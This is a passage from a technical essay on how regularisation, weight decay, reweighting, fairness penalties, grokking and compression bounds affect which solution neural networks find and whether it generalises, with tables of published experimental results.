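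Besides the lower rank of the attention matrices discussed earlier, Han and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the benefit. With more decay, a linear classifier could identify topics and sentiment more accurately from the models' internal activations, and the gap between training and held-out loss was smaller. These are correlations, and any of them could be a side effect rather than a cause. It is also unclear whether the benefit persists in much larger models. The result means that premise 1 has to specify what the regularisation is tuned for. The best decay for a model that someone will train further can differ from the best decay for predicting web text, and in these experiments it was often higher.

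### Does size itself favour simpler solutions?

Q Labs speculate that their large, heavily regularised models succeed because larger networks are more strongly biased towards simple solutions, which is in line with Wilson's view.

Part of the idea can be proved for linear models. Adding inputs never increases the norm of the smallest-norm exact fit, so a larger model can fit the data with smaller weights. But smaller weights need not mean a simpler function. In the earlier polynomial example, the straight line has a squared norm of 1, while the 15th-order fit with the smallest weights has a squared norm of only 0.07 but fluctuates far more.

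A common explanation for why neural networks find simple solutions is that these solutions occupy more volume in the space of weights. Suppose a simple solution tolerates changes to its weights that are 10% larger than those a complicated one tolerates. With d weights, the region around the simple solution then has 1.1^d times the volume. This is 2.6 times for ten weights and about 10⁴¹ times for a thousand, so a random search would almost never end at the complicated one. The argument assumes that training picks solutions roughly in proportion to volume, and that simple functions tolerate larger changes. Hu and Hodgkinson note that sharpness, or sensitivity to weight changes, correlates well with performance but doesn't fully explain it. In many networks, for example, we can double the weights of one layer and halve those of the next without changing the function, but this changes its measured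 sharpness.

The language-model experiments give little evidence that size alone acts as a regulariser. When Kim and colleagues fixed the number of passes at four and the weight decay at 0.1, larger models had a lower training loss but a higher held-out loss, so the extra parameters there mostly helped the models memorise. The tuned results fit two explanations equally well. Q Labs suggest that size strengthens a preference for simplicity, which weight decay then amplifies. Alternatively, larger models may simply represent more patterns and need more decay to keep them from memorising. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models of different sizes at the same training loss and measuring how simple their functions are, for instance by how far the models can be compressed without changing their predictions.

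## When a regulariser decides the outcome and when it has no effect

Weight decay made a large difference to language models trained on too little text, but turning it off in image classifiers can make almost no difference. The image classifier result casts doubt on premise 3, the claim that the regulariser determines which solution training finds.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers once with correct labels and once with random ones. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network, fitted all 50,000 random labels on CIFAR-10 without changes to the training settings. Its accuracy on test images was 9.8%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The network also fitted images of random noise. A full-sized Inception network fitted 95% of the random labels on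 ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

They also proved that a network with one hidden layer needs only 2n + d weights to produce any desired outputs on n different inputs of d numbers each. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images this is about 102,000 weights, and the networks in the experiment had over a million. The construction turns each input into a single number and sorts the examples by that number. Each hidden unit outputs zero until just before one example and rises from there. Later units don't affect earlier examples, so we can set the output weights in order, fitting one example at a time.

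Zhang and colleagues switched regularisers on and off to find out whether these explain the good results with correct labels. The table shows test accuracy. The first ImageNet figure also includes the effect of dropout, which they did not test separately on correct labels.

| Network | Augmentation and weight decay | Augmentation only | Weight decay only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 89.1% | 89.3% | 86.0% | 85.8% |
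| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 79.7% | 77.4% | 76.1% |
| Inception, ImageNet | 77.8% | 73.0% | 67.2% | 59.8% |

On CIFAR-10, weight decay changed accuracy by less than two points in every comparison and sometimes lowered it slightly. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation, because networks without it still generalised well and networks with it could still fit random labels. With weight decay and dropout, Inception still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels. These regularisers therefore don't confine training to a class small enough for the classical guarantees. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the random-label results also rule out the idea that training can only reach a small, simple part of the model class, since the same training procedure reached functions that fit meaningless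 labels.

The conclusion that regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation depends on the settings. On ImageNet, removing every regulariser raised the error from 22% to 40%, so regularisation was unnecessary only in the sense that the network still did far better than chance without it. Weight decay did prevent AlexNet from fitting random labels, so whether a regulariser is sufficient depends on the network and probably on the strength of the penalty.

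In a later version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues describe regularisation as breaking ties between solutions that agree with the data by choosing the least complex one. Gelman objects to this definition in *Thinking about statistical modeling, overfitting, and generalization error* (2023), replying that regularisation makes predictions more stable, whether or not there are ties to break and whether or not the result is less complex. The distinction is useful because some regularisers can't break ties between perfect fits.

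### Reweighting a model that fits everything

Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by a positive number, for example to make a hundred examples from a rare group count as much as ten thousand from a common one. A model that fits every example exactly has zero loss on each, so its weighted total is zero whatever the weights, and the weighting can't favour one exact fit over another.

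The multipliers affect the solution when a model can't fit every observation. For the observations x = (1, 2) with y = 5 and x = (1, 0) with y = 1, the best shared weight is 1.6 when both count equally, and it falls to 1.33 when the second counts nine times as much as the first. The unrestricted model fits both observations exactly, however they are weighted.

When many exact fits exist, reweighting might still affect which one training reaches, because it changes the path. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, with one class counting up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the weighting had a strong effect on how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the effect had gone. Networks with different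 weightings agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random seed. (The first figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which probably raises it.)

Flipping 5% of the training labels did not restore the effect of importance weighting, since the networks could fit the flipped labels too. Removing examples of one class did change the predictions, unlike giving them less weight. A squared penalty on the networks' weights restored some of the effect, but dropout did not.

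Byrd and Lipton's explanation is that training with the logistic loss tends towards the maximum-margin solution, the one with the widest gap between the two classes. That gap depends on where the nearest examples lie, not on how much each example counts. Training approaches this solution only as the model's weights grow very large, which a squared penalty prevents and dropout doesn't. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account along these lines in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Convergence is slow, so importance weighting may still work in practice when training is short. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but in Byrd and Lipton's study it took more than 100 passes for the share of examples that BERT put in each class to settle under the more extreme weightings.

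*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result that also covers methods that change the multipliers during training. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss.) If reweighted training of a linear model with squared loss and linearly independent training inputs reaches zero error, the final weights depend only on the starting point and the training examples. The earlier proof for gradient descent still applies, because reweighting changes only how much of each training input a step adds to the weights.

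The theorem extends to very wide neural networks, where the difference from ordinary training shrinks as the width grows. For linear classifiers with the logistic loss, the weights end up pointing in the maximum-margin direction for any multipliers that settle at positive values.

A penalty changes the result only in proportion to how much it worsens the fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues penalised the squared distance from the starting weights and showed that if the training loss still falls below ε, predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most order √ε. The same relation holds in the single-observation example, where, starting from zero, the prediction at (1, 0) moves by one fifth of the training error at every penalty strength. With λ = 0.05, the error at the training input is 0.05 and the prediction moves from 1 to 0.99. With λ = 5, the error is 2.5 and the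 prediction is 0.5.

This trade-off depends on measuring the penalty from the starting point. Among the exact fits, such a penalty is smallest at the one gradient descent finds anyway, so it can change the outcome only by making the fit worse. Ordinary weight decay is measured from zero, so its penalty can be smallest at a different exact fit. In the running example, gradient descent from (4, 0) stops at (4.2, 0.4), while adding very slight weight decay eventually leads to (1, 2), barely worsening the fit. The theorem also applies only to linear models and very wide fully connected networks, trained without early stopping.

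### Protecting the worst-off group

A classifier can be accurate on average and still fail on a small group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this with three data sets in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and pairs containing words such as "never" are usually contradictions.

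They compared ordinary training with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. But if a model fits every example, all groups have almost zero loss, so the model nearly minimises both objectives. The table gives results with standard regularisation, with a squared penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times as strong as the default, and with early stopping. The first two columns of figures are averages over all examples.

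| Data set and regularisation | Training accuracy, group DRO | Test accuracy, group DRO | Worst group's test accuracy, group DRO | Worst group's test accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100% | 97.4% | 76.9% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 99.1% | 96.6% | 84.6% | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 80.1% | 93.2% | 86.0% | 6.7% |
| CelebA, standard | 100% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
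| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.0% | 93.5% | 86.7% | 37.8% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 87.5% | 91.8% | 88.3% | 25.0% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 99.3% | 82.0% | 66.4% | 65.7% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 86.1% | 81.4% | 77.7% | 66.0% |

On CelebA, group DRO had no effect on worst-group accuracy until stronger regularisation stopped the network from fitting every training image. With that regularisation, group DRO more than doubled worst-group accuracy. Waterbirds is a partial exception, since group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there by 17 points even when the network fit the training set perfectly. Average test accuracy fell by between 0.6 and 4.2 points.

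The last column shows that the penalty alone doesn't help the worst group. With ordinary training, the strong penalty reduced that group's accuracy on Waterbirds from 60% to 21%. The penalty forces the network to make some mistakes, and the training objective determines which group they fall in. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so they fall in the smallest group, where they raise that average least.

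Even with a strong penalty, small groups overfit more than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of each group of n examples, an idea they took from structural risk minimisation. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 and would add 0.03 for a group of 3,500. The adjustment raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%.

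They also tried fixed importance weights with tuned regularisation, which did nearly as well as group DRO on the two image tasks but worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI. For non-convex losses, fixed weights that give the group DRO solution may not exist, much as a fixed penalty can fail to reproduce a constraint. A stronger squared penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI, so early stopping and weight penalties aren't always interchangeable.

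### A fairness penalty that vanishes

A penalty on unfairness can fall to almost zero in the same way. MinDiff, a method in TensorFlow's responsible AI toolkit, aims to make a classifier miss positive cases equally often in two groups. It penalises the difference between the network's outputs for the two groups' positive examples. A network that fits all its training labels gives every positive training example an output close to 1, so the penalty is almost zero even if the network's errors on new people are very unequal. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) call this an "illusion of fairness" in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*.

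In networks trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, the penalty's effect depended on network size. In a small network that could not fit all the training images, the strongest penalty reduced the gap between men and women from 49 to 37 percentage points. In the largest network, it reduced the gap only from 42.5 to 41.6 points, which is within the variation between runs. After about 20,000 steps, the large networks' training loss and training gap both reached zero, and the penalty stopped having any effect.

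For a fairer comparison, Veldanda and colleagues then gave each group its own decision threshold, chosen to keep the gap to at most 10 points, and measured the remaining test error. They also combined MinDiff with other regularisers. One of these, flooding, replaces the loss L with |L − b| + b, so that training raises the loss whenever it falls below b.

| Training on CelebA | Test error, smallest network | Test error, largest network |
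|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 5.92% | 5.76% |
| MinDiff | 6.36% | 6.07% |
| MinDiff and weight decay of 0.001 | 5.82% | 5.08% |
| MinDiff and weight decay of 0.1 | 6.15% | 6.57% |
| MinDiff and early stopping | 6.37% | 4.70% |
| MinDiff and flooding at 0.1 | 6.30% | 4.67% |

With early stopping or flooding, the largest network became the best, as premise 1 implies for a well-tuned regulariser. The table has no row for either method alone, so they might have lowered the error without MinDiff. But with early stopping, strengthening MinDiff from 0.5 to 1.5 cut the largest network's error from 5.45% to 4.70%, whereas without early stopping it raised the error slightly. So MinDiff did have an effect once the network no longer fitted all the training data. The best regulariser varied between data sets. On Waterbirds, flooding helped only a little, and early stopping and weight decay worked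 better.

A fairness penalty can also fail when the model's overall loss isn't zero. *FRAPPE* (2023) describes a test of MinDiff on the Adult data set that used group labels for only 0.1% of the training examples. The penalty soon vanished on those examples, while the gap on test data kept growing.

Some fairness penalties remain nonzero at a perfect fit. Demographic parity requires a classifier to give positive predictions equally often in both groups, whatever the true labels. If positive training labels are more common in one group, a perfect fit violates this requirement, and the penalty keeps pushing the model away from that fit.

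### Preferences that survive a perfect fit

In all these studies the remedy was to stop the model from fitting every training example. Byrd and Lipton find this unsatisfactory for importance weighting, because the designer wants to set how much each group counts but has to do it by adjusting the strength of an unrelated penalty, with no rule for choosing that strength.

The alternative is to prefer some exact fits over others. Zhai and colleagues discuss losses that require a larger margin for smaller groups. Suppose a classifier must separate a common class at position 0 from a rare class at position 3. The boundary with the widest gap is at 1.5, and reweighting doesn't move it. Requiring twice the margin for the rare class moves it to 1, which leaves more room for rare examples that differ from those in training. Both boundaries classify the training data perfectly. However, only some ways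 of imposing the margin change the final solution. Work that Zhai and colleagues cite found that multiplying a classifier's outputs by a factor for each class does, while adding a constant only affects how training gets there. They also recommend more data, augmentation and a better starting point, since the result of reweighted training depends on the examples and the start.

### Starting from a bad solution

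In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) tested how much the starting point matters by deliberately choosing a bad one. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels in each copy and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network to fit these labels, then continued training it on the original images with the correct labels. The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Every network fitted nearly all the correct training labels. Momentum, one of the additions they tried, carries part of each training step over into the next.

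| Added to plain stochastic gradient descent | Random start | Bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Squared penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Augmentation and squared penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The squared penalty adds less than three points from a random start, but from the bad start it adds 27 with no loss of training accuracy. The conclusion that explicit regularisation isn't necessary therefore holds only for ordinary starting points. Plain gradient descent ended close to the bad start, about a fifth of the final weights' length away, much as it stops at the nearest exact fit in a linear model. Other architectures and data sets gave similar results, though the damage varied.

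With all three additions, the distance from the bad start was 12 times the length of the final weights. This mostly reflects shrinkage, since a distance that large requires starting weights at least 11 times as long as the final ones. Liu and colleagues instead take it as a sign that regularisation helps the network escape by changing the landscape around the starting point.

An explicit penalty is one of several ways to leave a bad solution. Momentum worked about as well as augmentation from the bad start, although it adds no penalty. Liu and colleagues note that unusual learning-rate schedules might also be enough. Another method is to keep adding random noise to the labels during training, which keeps the learner moving at a perfect fit, where the gradient would otherwise vanish. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) started from a similar bad solution, with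 zero training loss and 48% test accuracy, and came within one percentage point of the accuracy reached from a random start.

### Grokking

Sometimes a regulariser visibly changes the solution long after the training data have stopped doing so. In grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2021, a network first memorises its training examples but does badly on new ones. After much more training, its accuracy on new examples rises to nearly 100%.

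The running example shows how weight decay can produce such a delay. Gradient descent starts at (4, 0) with a step size of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.001. After ten steps, the prediction at the training input is within 0.01 of the right value, 5, and the weights are close to (4.2, 0.4). From then on, the loss keeps the weights near the line of exact fits, while weight decay pulls them slowly along that line towards the point with the smallest norm. The prediction at (1, 0) is 4.2 after ten steps, 2.6 after 7,000 and 1.1 after 35,000, while the training error hardly changes. Halving the weight decay doubles the time this movement takes but leads to almost the same point.

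If the right weights are (1, 2), this looks like grokking. If they are (5, 0), the predictions at (1, 0) get worse instead. An explanation of grokking therefore has to show why the solution with smaller weights is also the one that generalises.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain grokking through the effect of weight decay on two kinds of circuit, or parts of a network. In clock arithmetic, for example, where 9 + 5 = 2, a memorising circuit stores the answer to each training sum separately, while a generalising circuit uses a method that works for all sums. Greater confidence in the correct answers lowers the training loss but takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is more efficient if it gives the same confidence with a smaller weight norm, and a network trained with weight decay ends up relying more on the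 more efficient circuit. Grokking occurs if the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

They checked this with a simulation containing two fixed tables of answers. The generalising table was right on all examples, and the other was right only on the training examples. Training adjusted only the strength of each table. When the generalising table was more efficient but slower to learn, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When it was less efficient, test loss never fell. When both tables were equally fast to learn, test loss fell without delay.

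Whether the memorising circuit disappears or only weakens depends on how its weight norm grows with its strength. Let g and m be the strengths of the generalising and memorising circuits, with squared norms of 1 and 4 at full strength, and suppose the training data require g + m = 1. In a one-layer network, the norm is proportional to strength, so the penalty is g² + 4m², which is lowest at g = 0.8 and m = 0.2. In a two-layer network, the norm grows as the square root of strength, so the penalty is g + 4m, which is lowest at g = 1 and m = 0. Writing a weight as a product has the same effect, because it turns a squared penalty into an absolute-value one.

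The theory also explains why the generalising circuit should be more efficient. A general method needs no change when the training set grows, whereas memorising requires a larger weight norm with each new example. Suppose the general method has a squared norm of 100 and memorising adds 0.5 per example. Memorising then has the smaller squared norm below 200 examples and the larger one above. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical data set size. It shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, which multiplies both squared norms equally.

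The theory led to four new predictions, which experiments confirmed. One was that networks trained on datasets near the critical size should show "semi-grokking", a late improvement that stops short of full accuracy. In the reported example, test accuracy settled at 83%. Successful new predictions are better evidence than an explanation fitted to known results, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the general method will be more efficient on other tasks. If a task has few possible inputs, even a training set containing all of them may be too small for the general method to be more efficient.

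Delayed generalisation may have causes other than weight decay. Varma and colleagues list rival explanations, including the size of the initial weights, spikes in the loss, and random movement among equally good solutions. Even without weight decay, a model can keep changing slowly after it fits the training data perfectly, as it does when it approaches the maximum-margin solution.

"Ungrokking", another of their predictions, is harder to explain in these other ways. They took a network that had already grokked and kept training it on a data set well below the critical size. The training loss alone should barely change such a network, because its general method already answers the remaining examples correctly. Yet the network went back to memorising, and its test accuracy collapsed. Weight decay, which had favoured the general method on the larger data set, now favoured memorisation.

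## Is the solution ranked first the right one?

A regulariser can determine which solution training returns and still select a bad one. Premise 4 is that the solution ranked first is the preferred one, which for now means the one accurate on new data. In the two-weight model, for example, a slight squared penalty selects (1, 2) even if the right weights are (5, 0).

Many researchers nevertheless think it is right most of the time to prefer the simplest solution that fits. This preference is a form of Occam's razor, the old maxim that simpler explanations are better, and some of the support for it comes from a theorem.

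### A guarantee for functions with short descriptions

The countable-hypothesis bound limits how far a function's error on new data can exceed its training error. Before seeing any data, the designer gives every function h that the model can represent a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. These weights are the prior. Wilson's proof has three steps and assumes n independent examples and an error between 0 and 1.

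1. For a single function chosen in advance, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). This is Hoeffding's inequality.
2. Each function gets its own margin t(h), set so that exp(−2n·t(h)²) = P(h)·δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.05. Functions with a high prior weight get narrow margins.
3. The probability that at least one function breaks its margin is at most the sum of all the P(h)·δ, which is at most δ.

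With probability at least 1 − δ, every function therefore satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

This holds for all functions at once, so it also holds for the one training picks. If each of K functions has prior probability 1/K, then ln(1/P(h)) is ln K, and the bound becomes the classical one for a class of K functions.

The bound holds for any prior chosen before seeing the data. Without that condition, a designer could train any network, then give it a prior weight of 1 and claim a tiny margin for it.

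A common choice is P(h) = 2^(−b), where b is the number of bits in a compressed description of h. These weights add up to at most 1 if no description is the beginning of another. The ideal b is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces h. Nobody can compute this in general, but the size of any compressed file of the model is an upper limit on it, apart from a small allowance for marking where the file ends. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound gives these margins.

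| Compressed size of the model | Largest gap between true and training error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 0.08 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.26 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.83 |

Above about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, the gap exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so a network with a billion weights gets a good guarantee if it compresses well.

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from one function to a distribution over good ones. If 1,024 equally weighted functions all work well, the description can be ten bits shorter because it doesn't have to specify which one to use.

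Suppose a network fits all 50,000 examples and compresses to 1,000 bits. Its true error is then at most about 8%, so no other solution can beat it by more than about eight percentage points. This is the closest the theorem comes to proving premise 4. The theorem gives only an upper bound on each solution's error, so it doesn't prove that a 1,000-bit solution is more accurate than a 10,000-bit one that fits equally well.

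### Bounds for image classifiers

ResNet-18 takes up about 350 million bits when stored in the usual way, so it needs drastic compression before the bound is informative. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained the first informative bounds for networks of practical size by compressing the networks after training, but described the bounds as "far from tight".

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, built the compression into training. They trained only a small set of numbers, which a fixed random matrix maps to all the network's weights, and then rounded those numbers to a few values. This compressed a network for the MNIST digits to 0.38 kilobytes, with a bound of 11.6% on its error. For CIFAR-10, the bound depended heavily on the prior.

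| Prior favours networks close to | Bound on CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|
| A random starting point | 58.2% |
| A network trained on ImageNet | 35.1% |
| A network trained on part of CIFAR-10 | 16.6% |

Wilson, a co-author of that paper, quotes the 16.6% to show how tight such bounds can be. But most of the learning behind that figure happened while the prior was being constructed, and the bound covers only the later adjustment, on images the prior had not used. Lotfi and colleagues found that the bound amounted to little more than an ordinary test on held-out images. Such a test gives a guarantee for any function, however complicated, and with 10,000 held-out images the margin for a single function is about 0.012. They conclude that bounds with such priors explain little about why networks generalise.

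The 58.2% is therefore the better measure of how much compressibility explains. It is far below 90%, but also far above the roughly 5% of CIFAR-10 test images that good networks misclassify. As far as anyone has measured it here, compressibility accounts for part of these networks' success.

The bound also changes as it should when the data changes. Shuffling the pixels made convolutional networks harder to compress, and shuffling the labels raised the bound to 100% for every network. The formula predicts the second result because 50,000 random labels in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and a network that has memorised them can't be compressed to fewer bits. Capacity measures such as the VC dimension give the same value for real and random labels.

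These guarantees apply to the compressed network, not the one people would normally use. Wilson replies that compressed networks often predict nearly as well, and that newer bounds for language models don't need this kind of compression. Lotfi and colleagues also concede that their bounds favour networks with fewer parameters, although larger ones tend to generalise better. Wilson cites later bounds that tighten as models grow.

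### The dispute over Occam's razor

Wilson uses these results to explain why large models work and to recommend building them by combining a flexible model with a preference for functions that compress well. Sterkenburg and colleagues think that this explanation relies on the word "simple" where earlier ones relied on a theorem. They start from the distinction, described earlier, between simple classes and simple functions. They treat theorems about small weights as results about classes too, because the proofs rely on the limited capacity of the class of all networks with small weights.

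They add that the simplicity of a single function depends on the language that describes it. For example, a language could assign the one-bit description 0 to a classifier defined by a table of a billion coin tosses, and start every other description with 1. If this classifier happened to fit 50,000 examples, the bound would guarantee that its true error is within 0.006 of its training error. The guarantee is valid because the classifier was singled out in advance, not because it is simple in the everyday sense. In practice, the guarantee would be useless because the classifier would get about half of any yes-or-no labels wrong.

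Wilson answers the point about languages with the invariance theorem. A program in one language can run in another if a compiler comes with it, so description lengths in the two languages differ by at most the length of the shortest compiler. Wilson puts this at kilobytes at most, which is negligible for terabytes of data but can matter for smaller data sets. Adding one kilobyte to a 1,000-bit description raises the margin for 50,000 examples from 0.08 to 0.25, whereas for a billion examples the margin stays below 0.002. The theorem also doesn't exclude contrived languages, because it allows a difference as long as the compiler, and the compiler for a language with the coin-toss table built in has to contain the table.

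Sterkenburg and colleagues' main objection is that a compression bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data are also compressible under the chosen prior. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this compressibility to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real data sets. That may well be true, but it is an assumption about the data that the theorem doesn't prove.

In Wilson's defence, the classical theory has a similar gap, because it leaves the designer to find a class that contains an accurate function. Like the classical theory, the compression bound holds for any source of independent examples, so anyone can train a network, measure its training error and file size, and calculate a guarantee without assuming that the world is simple. The guarantee is weaker if the network fits or compresses badly.

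Sterkenburg and colleagues answer this well by noting that Wilson's theorem is essentially structural risk minimisation with weights based on description length. If so, the theorem's guarantee depends on how few functions have short descriptions. Fewer than 2^1001 functions have descriptions of 1,000 bits or less, and this class is small whether or not its members are simple. The theorem also gives only a weak bound for the phenomenon that started the debate, good prediction after a perfect fit to noisy data. If 10% of 50,000 labels in ten classes are randomly wrong, a network that fits them all has to store the errors, which takes at least 39,000 bits. The margin in the bound is then at least 0.52, even if the network predicts well.

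Both sides have a point, because they want different things from the theorem. A designer can use it to certify a particular network after training, as Wilson says, but not to establish beforehand that the simplest exact fit will be the accurate one. Premise 4 needs something like that advance guarantee.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to close the gap, without endorsing any of them.

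- **The world is simple.** The philosopher E. K. Chen, for example, proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general assumption hard to credit. The success of machine learning might be evidence for it, but then it can't also explain that success.
- **The data are simple.** People choose what to record and how to classify it, and this may leave simple patterns in a data set. The idea fits curated image collections better than text gathered from the internet, which hardly anyone has constructed in this sense.
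- **Simplicity is a good guide in some domains.** Batterman and Woodward argue that natural images have particular statistical regularities, such as power laws, which deep networks are well suited to exploit. This gives up on a general principle and leaves researchers to examine each domain separately.

The domain-by-domain approach involves the most limited claim and is the easiest to test. It also fits the evidence best, because the bias of standard networks toward simple solutions suits some kinds of data much better than others.

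### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to refute any general ranking. In David Wolpert's version, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no problems. If only one example is unseen, each problem where its label is "yes" can be paired with a problem that has the same training examples but where the label is "no". The learner makes the same prediction in both, so it is right in one of the two. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version concerns single tasks rather than averages. For every learner, there is some task on which that learner probably does badly while another learner succeeds perfectly.

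It follows that no regulariser ranks the right solution first on every problem, so premise 4 can't be true without some assumption about the problem. The theorems give no reason to prefer a small model, because restricting the model also favours some problems over others.

The no-free-lunch theorems also don't show that a general preference for simplicity fails on real problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that almost all the problems in Wolpert's average have patternless labels. At most one in 2^(k−1) strings of bits can be shortened by k bits. Of all the possible sets of 50,000 yes-or-no labels, less than one in 10²⁹ can be shortened by even 100 bits. Real labels can routinely be shortened by much more. The team used trained networks as compressors and shortened the labels of most of the tabular data sets they tried,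 and of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

They also found that one ranking can be useful in very different domains. They arranged tabular data on advertising clicks and airline delays as images and trained convolutional networks on them. Compression bounds accounted for most of the networks' accuracy, although neighbouring "pixels" in these images are unrelated. Language models, even with random weights, gave higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions.

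*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that the preference for simple functions has to be strong because the number of possible functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. A mild preference would be outweighed by the number of complex functions. The paper finds that networks favour simple functions roughly in proportion to 2^(−K), where K is the complexity, which is just enough to offset the doubling. It adds that a much stronger preference could make complex functions too hard to find.

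This evidence shows that real data have a lot of structure, which is a weaker claim than premise 4. Highly structured data can still favour a function that is not the simplest one available.

Designers can often test whether the solution ranked first is the right one. If they compare a million candidate models on 10,000 held-out examples, every model's true error is within 0.03 of its measured error, according to the countable-hypothesis bound with equal weights for all the candidates. Goldblum and colleagues also report that choosing between many learning algorithms by cross-validation leads to little overfitting. This makes it easy to find out which ranking works, as long as new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones.

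### When the simplest feature is the wrong one

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets in which several features each predict the label. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces in its best decision boundary. A "linear" feature needs one piece, which separates the negative examples from the positive ones. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in five or seven bands, so the boundary needs four or six pieces.

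The networks used only the simplest feature. When the data had one linear feature and many slab features, all equally reliable, scrambling every slab feature had no effect on the networks' predictions, while scrambling the linear feature made them no better than chance. This held even with 249 slab features. The networks were able to learn the slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear feature was absent.

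The same thing happened with images. Each picture had an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard architectures reached 100% accuracy using only the digits, although one of them reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone. If the digits matched the labels only in the training set, such a network would fail entirely in use. A feature that predicts the labels in training but not in use is called a shortcut.

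Ignoring the other features doesn't lower test accuracy as long as the simple one is fully reliable. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear feature correct only 95% of the time and kept the seven-band slabs at 100%.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Networks on training data | 98.4% to 99.9% |
| Networks on test data | 94.0% to 94.9% |
| Best possible with the linear feature | 95% |
| Best possible with a slab feature | 100% |

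The networks relied on the linear feature and memorised most of the training examples where that feature gave no information. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't change this. This is the plainest kind of failure of premise 4, because it occurs on new data from the same source as the training data.

The result also counts against the idea that networks prefer short descriptions. With 50,000 training examples, the linear feature would leave 5,000 labels undetermined, and memorising them takes about 5,000 bits. Specifying the positions of the slab's six cuts takes perhaps a hundred, so a regulariser that minimised description length would have chosen the slab. These networks prefer boundaries with few pieces, and in this case that preference leads to a solution with a longer description.

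Averaging several networks did not solve the problem, since all of them ignored the slabs. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, did not solve it either. But the data sets are artificial, and their features differ far more in complexity than features in ordinary photographs might. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier evidence as "semi-synthetic" and attributes this to the lack of a general definition of a feature. It defines features for networks with a single hidden layer and establishes the bias in those networks. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, simply because one group's examples are harder for the model.

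### Models that agree in testing and differ in use

Held-out data can't reveal a bad ranking if the candidate solutions all do equally well on them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

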